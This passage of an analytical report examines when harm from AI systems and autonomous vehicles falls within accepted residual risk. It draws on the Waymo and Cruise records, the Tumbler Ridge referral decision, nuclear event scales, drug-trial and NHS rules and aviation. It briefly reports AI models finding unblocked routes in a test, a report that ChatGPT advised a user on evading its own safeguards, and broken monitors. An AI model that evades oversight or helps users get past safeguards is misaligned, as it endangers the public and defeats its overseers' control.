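As with the robotaxi company's allowed rate, a company has to set the limit before any errors occur. If it expects one serious procedural error every two years, three or more in a single year would happen by chance only about 1.4% of the time. If it expects two a year, three or more would happen in about a third of years.

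Anthropic's errors with the chain of thought look like a pattern by most of these tests. The same kind of error recurred and lasted through several releases. Redwood also suspects, though it calls this speculation, that many groups were building training tasks without anyone responsible for checking all of them. OpenAI made the same mistake, which suggests that it is easy to make when a company builds training tasks at this scale. This makes Anthropic look less unusual but gives no reassurance about the industry. The pattern is strong evidence about how Anthropic checks its training tasks, but much weaker evidence about other safeguards, such as how it protects its models from theft.

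People inside the industry disagree about the Hugging Face incident. Mills reports that some at OpenAI see it as a one-off, because the test was unusual and involved an unreleased model, and they expect later incidents to be less severe. Other executives and safety researchers doubt that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since models keep finding routes nobody thought to block. The unusual test reasonably explains the severity of that incident, but it is a poor explanation for similar failures elsewhere, including Anthropic's four, which involved a different company's models and began with an ordinary misunderstanding about a network connection.

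## When severe harm falls within accepted residual risk

A death may hardly affect a safety claim that allowed for it, as the earlier example of a fatal crash showed. In Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Philip Koopman, the lead technical contributor to UL 4600, says that an "acceptably safe" driverless car has an acceptably low rate of losses, but "it's not going to be zero". However, after a death, a company may say the risk had been accepted when nobody had accepted it beforehand.

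### Tolerable risk

IEC's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the electrical standards body's online vocabulary, takes its definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is for people who write safety standards. Tolerable risk is risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". No single level of risk is therefore tolerable everywhere, and the tolerable level can change even if the product doesn't. Few buyers today would tolerate a new car as dangerous as those of the 1960s. ISO/IEC (2014) added provisions on vulnerable consumers when revising the guide, so who bears a risk matters as well as its size.

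Under ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, the manufacturer sets criteria in advance for which risks it will accept, reduces each risk, and compares what remains with those criteria. If a remaining risk is too high and reducing it further is impractical, the manufacturer may still argue that the medical benefit outweighs it. After the device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep checking for new hazards and for known risks that are larger than it estimated.

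British safety law also requires employers to keep reducing risk. Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, an employer may leave a risk in place only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when an unsupported tunnel collapsed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive generally treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

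Under ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), a low rate of harm doesn't by itself make the remaining risk acceptable. Suppose a company's delivery robots injure fewer people than its limit allows, but the company knows that a £10,000 software change would prevent one broken leg a month. If it doesn't make the change, it can't count the next broken leg as accepted risk.

### Five tests

A harm falls within accepted risk if it passes five tests:

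1. **Foresight.** The developer had identified this kind of failure before the incident.
2. **Frequency.** Such harms, including this one, have happened no more often than a limit that somebody stated beforehand.
3. **Protection.** The protective measures worked as well as the developer had claimed.
4. **Assumptions.** The conditions behind the risk estimate held at the time.
5. **Authority.** Someone entitled to accept the risk did so, on honest information.

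If an incident fails any of these tests, the claim that the system is safe enough is in question until the developer repairs the argument for it. For example, if a screening tool misses a tumour in a 15-year-old and its maker had tested it only on adults, the hospital can't cite the error rate for adults. The tool may work equally well on teenagers, but someone has to test it on them to find out.

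A broken rule should count only if it could have contributed to the harm or if the risk estimate relied on it. An uncalibrated scanner would count, for example, but an unsigned holiday form would not. Without this condition, these tests would arguably be too strict, because an investigator who looks hard enough will find a broken rule behind almost any accident.

The authority test is easy to overlook because it concerns people's conduct and may not involve the machine at all. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise later admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation.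 Even if the crash fell within the risk that California had accepted, the state could no longer rely on what Cruise told it about that risk.

### A diagnosis missed within the published error rate

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. It gives a result without a specialist looking at the images. In the trial behind the authorisation, it missed about 13% (95% confidence interval about 9% to 18%) of the patients whose disease was severe enough that the system was supposed to detect it. The investigators had set a goal beforehand of missing less than 15%.

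Suppose the system clears a woman who has the disease, and she loses sight in one eye before her next examination. The hazard was foreseeable and the error rate was public, so the case passes the foresight test.

The frequency test is harder to apply. If ten of a clinic's patients have the disease, the clinic should expect one or two misses, and five or more would happen by chance in only about one in 200 such clinics. But the clinic doesn't know how many of its patients have the disease, because nobody re-examines the ones the system cleared. It learns only of the misses that later come to light. To estimate the real miss rate, it could ask a specialist to reread a random sample of the images.

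The other tests depend on what happened at the clinic. The maker intended the system for adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and tested it with a particular camera. If the clinic used a different camera, the published rate may not apply. Regular screening also protects patients, because a later examination can catch what an earlier one missed. If the clinic promised a reminder after a year and never sent it, that protection failed. And if the staff told her that the test never misses anything, she accepted the risk based on false information.

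An average can also hide large differences between patients. A system that misses 5% of cases in three quarters of its patients and 37% in the rest has an overall miss rate of 13%. Patients in the smaller group face about three times the published risk, and the regulator who accepted 13% may never have considered the higher rate.

### Waymo's crash record

The data on driverless cars is much better than the data on most AI systems. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, operates in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles there without a human driver. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets in the same areas.

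| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury crashes involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury crashes involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crashes involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

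The counts in the first two rows follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's counts, not uncertainty in the human figures, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Even so, chance alone could not plausibly explain differences this large.

There are still too few data to tell whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers, as Waymo acknowledges. At the recent US average of about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have caused 3.7 deaths over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. Cars exactly as deadly as that average would have a 29% chance of causing two or fewer deaths over the same distance.

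Another limit is that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Independent work mostly supports the general picture. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers overall, but more in Austin.

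Strictly, none of these figures is a budget. Waymo writes that they don't establish whether its cars are "safe enough", a question it leaves to its safety case. An outsider can say that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, but can't apply the frequency test without the limits in the safety case.

### Two fatal crashes and an injured child

In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit several vehicles waiting at a red light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. The hazard was obvious, but a stopped car can do little about it. The death belongs in Waymo's totals because they include crashes that were other people's fault, but it is hardly evidence against any claim about how the car drives.

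The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car occurred in March 2018, when an Uber test vehicle hit a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) attributes the crash partly to the software's poor handling of pedestrians outside official crossings, so the case fails the foresight test. Koopman and Widen add that the death came much earlier than expected from human fatality rates. The protection also failed, because the test driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was looking at a phone.

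On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

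Waymo had foreseen this kind of event, and lists pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars among the situations its vehicles regularly encounter. Its vehicles also have pedestrian injury crashes very infrequently, with seven where human drivers would have had about 93. If Waymo's figures are right, the brakes and sensors worked as intended.

It remains unclear whether 17 mph was too fast. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. Waymo's comparison does not settle this if the model starts the human driver at the same speed, because a careful driver might have slowed to 10 mph on seeing the double-parked cars. The crash therefore supports Waymo's claim about how quickly its cars react, but does not show whether they drive as carefully near schools as a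 good driver would.

### Koopman and Widen's objection

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, think the industry relies too heavily on the average. They accept that driverless cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers, but consider this only one of several conditions.

Their first argument concerns negligence, where courts judge a driver by what happened in the case before them. Someone who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want the law to hold a computer driver to the same standard and to make the manufacturer responsible. Under that standard, a company whose car runs a red light and kills a pedestrian could not defend itself by showing that its fleet had halved road deaths.

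The second argument is about who gets hurt, because the people who bear the new risk may get none of the benefit. Koopman and Widen imagine driverless cars that halve deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They also cite the researcher Noah Goodall, who suggests that the public may reject a car that kills 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it saves 900 lives overall.

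They also doubt that a good average is always due to the software. Suppose a new self-driving car with automatic emergency braking crashes less often than the older cars around it, but would crash even less often with a human driving. The benefit of the braking system then masks the harm from the self-driving software. And because every car in a fleet runs the same software, one faulty update could cause many severe crashes before the company withdraws it, and no earlier average would have predicted them.

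Waymo's data show large reductions in injury crashes for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, so there is no sign that the cars have shifted risk from passengers to these groups. A study of insurance claims found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers of recent cars, most of which have modern safety features, so better equipment alone is an unlikely explanation. Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Waymo still has 48% fewer of these collisions than expected, so the people at risk of them also benefit, though less than others do. The published results don't include children as a separate group, and Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

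Another reply is that delaying deployment leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study which found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Koopman and Widen concede that a rule against shifting risk may limit the technology's benefits.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A court can make a company pay for a negligent crash while the regulator lets the fleet continue, because the crash refutes the claim that the car obeys traffic law but barely affects the claim that the fleet injures fewer people than human drivers. A company can often fix the bad behaviour and keep the benefit, and ALARP then requires it to do so. The hard cases are those where no fix exists and withdrawing the cars would cause more deaths than it prevents. In those cases, Koopman and Widen's objection is a good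 reason to compensate the people who bear the extra risk and to give them a say, but a weaker reason to accept more deaths overall.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral decision

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the town's secondary school, and then killed herself. Another 27 people were hurt, according to The Next Web (2026). In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account. About a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Some recommended contacting Canadian police, but the company's leadership decided against it.

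OpenAI gave its reasons in a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks after the shooting. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, writes that OpenAI banned the account in June but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for telling the police. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

Any threshold for reporting accounts to police leaves some residual risk. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who will attack someone. If it reports every account, police receive 2,000 reports for each attacker, and may visit thousands of people who were writing crime novels or venting their anger. If it reports only the 200 most alarming accounts, it might catch three attackers and miss two. The company could defend that choice openly, and the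 two missed attackers would fall within the residual risk it had said it would accept.

O'Leary gives no such figure, so nobody can apply the frequency test to the decision. The foresight test is easy to pass, because OpenAI had built a system to look for violent users. The protection test fails by OpenAI's own account, because its system for detecting banned users who return missed her. O'Leary says only that this system "seeks to identify" repeat offenders, but a ban does little to reduce risk if the user can open another account.

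In setting the threshold, OpenAI also seems to have wrongly assumed that a user would discuss the target, means and timing of an imminent attack with a chatbot. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible because a user may not do so. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account. Changing a rule after a disaster doesn't prove that the old one was unreasonable. But according to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on these criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned, including this one.

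The authority test is the most disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports on thirty lawsuits in which people who were at the school allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team had any part in the decision or that public relations influenced it. MobileSyrup (2026) quotes more of his statement, in which he says that staff make the hardest decisions within standards meant "to minimize discretion".

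If Kwon is right, OpenAI followed its rule, and the deaths count against the claim that the rule was adequate. If the plaintiffs are right that the people qualified to judge the threat did not have the final say, the shooting also showed that a claim about OpenAI's process did not hold. In either case, the people of Tumbler Ridge did not know they bore the risk, and no public body had approved the threshold on their behalf.

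British Columbia has sued as well. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the province's argument that OpenAI "assumed the risk" of the consequences of its silence, and that one call to the police could have prevented the shooting. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI argues that the case also involves local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools. Whether a call would have prevented the attack depends on how the police would have responded, so the effect of OpenAI's decision is still unknown.

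The conversations would help show whether the threat met the threshold. McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the records sealed, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same free speech protection as books. In early December a California judge ordered the records' release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm this, they are also evidence against OpenAI's claims about how the model behaves, even if the decision not to call the police was reasonable.

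### Accepting a risk after the event

A company that responds to a death by saying "no system is perfect" should be able to produce a dated document showing how much harm it had accepted and who approved it, because the statement is true of every product, regardless of how many people the product kills.

A company can also make a bad record fit a limit by deciding after the incidents which data to count. Suppose a robotaxi firm allows for one serious crash per 50 million miles and has three in its first 10 million miles in a new city. If it adds 240 million miles from other cities, where it had two serious crashes, its overall rate is one per 50 million. Pooling can be legitimate, as when Waymo combines miles from many software versions because dividing them would leave too few for reliable statistics. But the company should decide beforehand which miles it will pool, and it should still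 explain any cluster of crashes in one city or software version.

Hindsight can mislead critics too. After a shooting, a violent conversation looks like an obvious warning, although reviewers may have seen hundreds like it from people who never hurt anyone. An investigator could mix the June 2025 conversations with those from other flagged accounts, remove the names, and ask experienced threat assessors which ones they would report. If most of them picked out Van Rootselaar's, the original decision would be hard to defend. If few did, the case would cast more doubt on whether chat logs can identify attackers than on the reviewers' judgment.

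### Catastrophes have no budget

A limit on ordinary accidents permits a certain number of actual harms, but a limit on catastrophes permits practically none. The sketch by Buhl, Sett and colleagues, for example, uses a threshold of a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. At that rate, a system would average one such event in ten million years of operation. Even if 1,000 systems each ran for ten years exactly at the limit, the chance of a catastrophe among them would be about 1 in 1,000.

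If a catastrophe happened in a system's third year, its developer could call it bad luck, and improbable things do happen, as when somebody wins the lottery. But a lottery has millions of tickets and known odds, while the developer's figure of one in ten million is an estimate that rests on a long argument, any step of which may be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out, in discussing the risks of particle accelerators, that when an argument yields a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is flawed may be much larger. Someone who was 99.9% confident in the developer's estimate, and thought the yearly chance was 1 in 1,000 if the estimate was wrong, would be only about 9% confident in it after the catastrophe.

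A regulator can still reasonably accept a very small chance of catastrophe in return for large benefits. The decision to run the system may have been right on the evidence available, but it doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable if one occurs. Investigators should then presume that the risk estimate was wrong, and regulators should reconsider every other system whose approval relied on the same argument.

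## How nuclear power, medicine and aviation rate events that did no harm

Meltdowns are too rare and disastrous for nuclear regulators to learn how safe reactors are by counting them, so they also study the far more common events in which part of a plant's protection failed but no harm followed. Drug regulators, hospitals and airlines have to pick out the important events from thousands of reports, and the amount of harm is only one of the things they consider.

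### The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed this scale, known as INES, in 1990. It has seven levels, and its designers wanted each to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and Levels 4 to 7 are "accidents". The Chernobyl accident is rated Level 7, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident Level 5, and an event that kills one person through radiation Level 4.

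Under the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), an assessor rates an event's effect on three things: people and the environment, the barriers and controls that contain radioactive material at large facilities, and defence in depth, the layers of protection that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. The event receives the highest of the three ratings. Most events are failures of equipment or procedures that have no consequences, so nearly all events would be at zero on a scale based only on consequences. An event that affects only defence in depth cannot be rated above Level 3.

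To rate such an event at a running reactor, the assessor asks how much protection was left, and how often the plant should expect the emergency that the protection is for. If the emergency did not happen, the levels are as follows:

| Protection left | Emergency expected (more than 1 in 100 per year) | Emergency possible (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) | Emergency unlikely (rarer still) |
|---|---|---|---|
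| All of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The minimum that the plant's operating rules allow | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than the rules allow, but enough to cope | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Not enough to cope | 3 | 2 | 1 |

For example, a plant may have four diesel generators in case it loses grid power, which is an expected emergency. If one generator fails a routine test while the others are available, the event is rated Level 0. If staff find that all four have been out of order for a month, the event is probably rated Level 3, even though the grid never failed. Ratings are mostly higher when an emergency does happen. An unlikely emergency is rated Level 2 even if every safety system works, because preventing such emergencies is the plant's first layer of protection.

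In one of the IAEA's worked examples, a reactor's water intake froze over, which put all four of its backup generators out of action for about an hour. Grid power stayed on during that hour and failed just over an hour later, when two of the generators were running again. The IAEA rates the event Level 3, although it harmed no one.

The assessor can add one level if the event reveals a wider weakness, such as inadequate procedures, a poor safety culture, or a single cause that could disable several safeguards at once. In one example, staff found a tiny leak in a pipe that supplies emergency cooling water. The event would have been rated Level 2 if the pipe had broken. The assessor subtracted one level because the pipe had only leaked, then added it back because the other emergency pipes had similar defects.

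This extra level is the part of INES that comes closest to measuring evidential weight. The rest of the defence-in-depth rating measures how close an event came to being an accident. In one case, a hospital technician's radiation badge recorded a high dose, but investigators concluded that she had never received it. The event was still rated Level 1 because the hospital had done nothing about the reading until an inspection.

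INES uses the highest of three ratings, so a harmless event can still register on the scale, but the final number doesn't show what kind of event it was. The frozen water intake and the theft of a radiotherapy source that caused one person to lose a finger are both rated Level 3. This matters less because the IAEA intends INES only for explaining events to the public, and warns against using it to decide on emergency measures or to compare the safety of different plants.

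### Accident precursors and Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a probability instead of choosing a level. Since 1979 its accident sequence precursor programme has estimated how likely damage to a reactor core was, given what had already gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes two calculations. If an emergency happened, analysts calculate the probability that it would end in core damage, given the equipment that was out of order. If equipment was faulty but no emergency happened, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. An event is normally a "precursor" if the result is at least 1 in a million, an "important" precursor if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and a "significant" one if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

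In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, probably for six to eight years, and corroded the steel. According to the NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005), only a stainless steel lining still held back the cooling water over an area of about 16.5 square inches, but the lining did not break.

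Later that year the plant's owner found two more faults. After a break in the cooling system, emergency pumps draw spilled water from a sump at the bottom of the building and send it back to the core. Loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump. The high-pressure pumps would also have failed if the water had carried fibres from the debris.

The NRC analysed all three faults together over the year before the discovery. The most dangerous chain of events had three steps:

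- **A large break in the cooling system.** The usual probability is about 5 in a million per year. With the corroded lid, it was about 3 in 100.
- **A blocked sump.** The probability of this after a large break was 20%.
- **No recovery.** The probability that the blocked sump would not supply enough water for cooling was 80%.

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.2 and 0.8 gives about 0.005. Other chains of events, such as smaller breaks, bring the total to 0.006, or 6 in 1,000.

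The NRC (2004) published the preliminary analysis, which gave the same estimate, along with a list of 18 significant precursors since 1979. Only four, including Three Mile Island, had scored higher than the corroded lid. The estimate is rough, since it ranged from 2 in 1,000 to 30 in 1,000 depending on assumptions about the sump. It also covers only damage to the core, and the containment building might still have protected the public from that damage.

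Inspectors had already rated the three faults one at a time. The lid got the worst rating, red, for a risk of at least 1 in 10,000. The sump got yellow, which starts at 1 in 100,000, and the pumps got white, which starts at 1 in a million. The combined risk was far higher because the corroded lid made a break more likely and the other two faults made a break more dangerous. An AI developer could make the same mistake if one team assessed a jailbreak and another assessed a broken monitor, each assuming that the other safeguard works.

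The discovery had large consequences, although the event hurt nobody. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes a shutdown that lasted until 2004, a fine of more than $5 million (the largest in the agency's history), and another $28 million in a settlement with the Department of Justice. A task force made 51 recommendations, and extra inspections continued until 2009. The NRC did not finish calculating the 6 in 1,000 figure until January 2005, after it had confirmed that the plant was ready to restart, so it cannot have used the figure to decide whether to close the plant. Such figures are more useful for ranking events, reporting to Congress, and checking whether computer models of plants predict the right kinds of accident.

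The programme also shows that the number of events can be a poor measure of risk. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how analysts sorted 165 event reports from 2024, examined 24 closely, and identified ten precursors, including one that had no event report. Two of the 74 precursors in the decade to 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk.

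### Serious and unexpected reactions in drug trials

A company testing a new drug must quickly report some patient reactions to regulators. *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an international guideline published by the US drug regulator (FDA), sets two separate tests for these reactions. A reaction is *serious* if it kills the patient, threatens their life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. It is *unexpected* if its nature or severity does not match the product information, which for an unapproved drug is the investigator's brochure.

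Normally, only a reaction that is both serious and unexpected requires an expedited report. If the reaction was fatal or life-threatening, the company has seven days to notify regulators and another eight to send a full report. It has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions.

Suppose the brochure for a cancer drug lists fatal infections as a known reaction, because the drug weakens the immune system, and a trial patient dies of such an infection. The death is serious but expected, so the company would not ordinarily send regulators an expedited report. If the brochure listed only mild infections, the same death would be unexpected, and the company would have to notify regulators within a week.

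A reaction counts as "expected" only if somebody has observed it before and the brochure describes it. Being predictable from the drug's chemistry isn't enough. A more severe or more specific form of a listed reaction also counts as unexpected. If the brochure lists hepatitis, the first case of fulminant hepatitis, a sudden and often deadly form, still requires an expedited report. By the same standard, an AI developer's general warning that "the model can make mistakes" would not make any particular failure expected.

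Under the FDA guideline, a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious, expected reaction may also require a rapid report. So may a major finding from an animal study, such as evidence that the drug causes cancer. Such a finding can change the balance of the drug's benefits and risks even if no patient has been harmed.

Apart from such exceptions, the rule does not require urgent reports of surprises that are not serious, such as an unexpected rash that clears up in a day. "Life-threatening" also refers to the danger the patient was actually in, not to what a more severe reaction might have done. The rule is therefore a poor model for jailbreaks, where a harmless surprise may be the only warning before somebody misuses the same technique.

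### What England's health service investigates

From 2010, England's National Health Service had national rules for investigating "serious incidents". An incident could qualify because of its consequences or because there was a lot to learn from it, but the detailed criteria were mostly about harm, such as unexpected or avoidable deaths and injuries. Hospitals had to finish most investigations within 60 working days.

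For *Closing investigations*, Mesinioti, Macrae and colleagues interviewed 49 staff at six NHS organisations about these rules. They found that focusing on harm levels and deadlines often got in the way of learning. They describe an "industry of investigations" that risked becoming a box-ticking exercise. Because severe harm occurs irregularly, the rules also made the workload unpredictable. Investigators often lacked the time or training to do the work well. The NHS was replacing the rules at the time of the interviews, which may have made staff more willing to criticise them.

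The new rules, NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework*, abolish the category of serious incidents. Hospitals have limited resources for investigation, and NHS England argues that they learn little when they respond to the same kind of incident repeatedly just because each one crossed a subjective threshold of harm. Each organisation now examines its own record of incidents and publishes a plan for responding to them. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) advises investigating when the causes are poorly understood and little is being done about them. If the causes are well known and the hospital is already working on them, the guide advises putting effort into the improvements instead.

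Suppose a hospital has investigated ten falls caused by the same faulty bed rails and is replacing the rails. An eleventh patient then falls and breaks a hip. The hospital must speak to the patient and record the fall, but it need not investigate again if it is checking that the new rails work. In the same week, a nurse notices that new software has swapped two patients' doses and corrects them before either patient takes the wrong one. The dosing error is the better one to investigate, even though it harmed no one, because nobody understands it yet.

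Harm still matters in some cases. Hospitals must investigate any death that was more likely than not due to problems in care, even if they think they know the cause. But since September 2025, they no longer have to fully investigate "Never Events", a national list of errors that hospitals are supposed to be able to prevent.

Evaluations so far have mostly examined whether staff like the framework and can use it. NHS England says an independent evaluation of 17 early adopters found widespread support. HSSIB, England's healthcare safety investigator, also found staff positive in *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift under patient safety incident investigation* (2025), but called for more resources to make practice consistent nationally. It adds that the change had no central funding, that investigations involving several organisations often cover only part of a patient's treatment,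 and that coroners' expectations can influence how a hospital responds. Patient Safety Learning wants a full evaluation and a national standard for judging the hospitals' plans.

None of these findings shows that the new framework prevents more harm than the old one. The new framework also makes it easier for hospitals to avoid embarrassing investigations by saying that they already understand the problem. A hospital that says this should at least have to produce the earlier investigation and show that the repair is working.

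### Which barriers remained in aviation

Airlines receive many reports of events that ended safely and need a quick way to sort them. In 2010 ARMS, a working group of aviation safety specialists, published a method called event risk classification. The assessor judges what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had become an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers against that accident were.

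Suppose two airliners are on course to collide. In one case, the controller notices several minutes ahead and turns one of them away, while the collision warning systems in both cockpits are working. In the other, the controller doesn't notice, the warning systems fail, and the aircraft miss each other by luck. Nobody is hurt in either case, and the most credible accident in both is a collision. But the first event scores 50, because effective barriers remained, and the second scores 2,500, the maximum. The highest-scoring events require immediate investigation, while the lowest-scoring ones go into a database that the airline uses to look for trends.

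The count of remaining barriers includes the one that stopped the event but not those that had already failed. As with Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks, a low score doesn't mean that every safety claim held. If a warning system said to never fail gives no warning but three other barriers hold, the score is still low, so the airline also needs a record of what failed.

Aviation investigators also consider more than actual damage when they decide what to investigate. In November 2025 an aircraft landed hard at Camden Airport in New South Wales, went out of control and left the runway. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, classed the event as an accident but published only a short summary without investigating. It bases such decisions on many factors, including how much an investigation is likely to improve safety.

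### The systems compared

| System | What it measures | How it combines the measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear event scale | Harm to people and the environment, damage to radiological barriers, loss of defence in depth | The highest rating counts | A public explanation, and notice to other countries from Level 2 |
| Accident precursors | Probability of core damage, given what had failed | A model of the plant combines all faults present at the same time | A ranking, and a report to Congress for significant precursors |
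| Drug trials | Seriousness and unexpectedness | A reaction normally has to meet both tests | A report to regulators within 7 or 15 days |
| NHS framework | How well the causes are understood, and what the hospital is doing about them | Judgement, under a published plan, with compulsory investigation of some deaths | An investigation, a shorter review or work on improvements |
| Event risk classification | Most credible accident, and effectiveness of the remaining barriers | A grid gives a score for each pair of answers | Immediate investigation, further assessment or an entry in a database |

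How a rating system combines its measures can matter as much as which measures it uses. If every safeguard on a dangerous system fails for a month and no harm results, a rule that takes the highest rating still flags the event, but a rule that requires serious harm misses it. If a patient dies of a known reaction at the known rate, the drug rule does not require an urgent report, whereas a rule that took the higher of harm and surprise would require one for every such death.

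Unlike the Basel test for banks, none of the five directly measures how strongly an event counts against a stated safety claim. The drug rule comes closest because it compares each reaction with a document the company wrote beforehand. AI developers could easily adopt that part by listing the failures they have already seen, and how often they occur, in each model's safety report.

### Why AI is harder to rate

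The nuclear calculations depend on knowledge that AI developers mostly lack. Reactor analysts have a list of possible emergencies, estimates of how often each occurs, and a model of the equipment that should respond. They also have decades of records from plants whose designs change slowly. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a general-purpose chatbot could contribute to a disaster, and each new model starts with a short record. A figure such as 6 in 1,000 for a jailbreak would mostly reflect the analyst's guesses. The two aviation questions need less data, although people may still disagree about the most credible accident.

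Even the nuclear industry's knowledge has gaps. The NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* acknowledges that the agency had described the kind of damage found at Davis-Besse as unforeseen. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a review of the lessons for the US Department of Energy, contrasts that damage with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. In hindsight, earlier seal damage and foam impacts were obvious warnings of the shuttle accidents. The corroded reactor lid was closer to the first of its kind, and analysts could calculate the danger only after workers had found the hole.

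Deliberate attacks are a further difficulty. The IAEA does not intend INES for security incidents or malicious acts, which would exclude most jailbreaks. Storms occur whether or not the backup generators are working, but an attacker can look for the moment or the wording that gets past a safeguard.

A nuclear plant that finds its backup generators have been broken for a month can tell from its records whether the grid failed during that time. An AI developer that finds its monitor has been off for a month cannot tell so easily whether anyone misused its system, because the monitor was meant to detect that. People try to misuse popular chatbots every day, so the developer cannot know whether the event was a near miss until it has searched that month's logs.

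## What AI laws and company frameworks treat as a reportable incident

A developer that finds its monitor has been off for a month may be legally required both to report the failure to a regulator and to revise its argument that the model is safe. Most AI laws require a report only after serious harm. The main exceptions are a European rule about updating a model's safety report and a category of reportable incident in two American laws that covers models deceiving their developers.

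### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to" one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
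- serious harm to property or the environment

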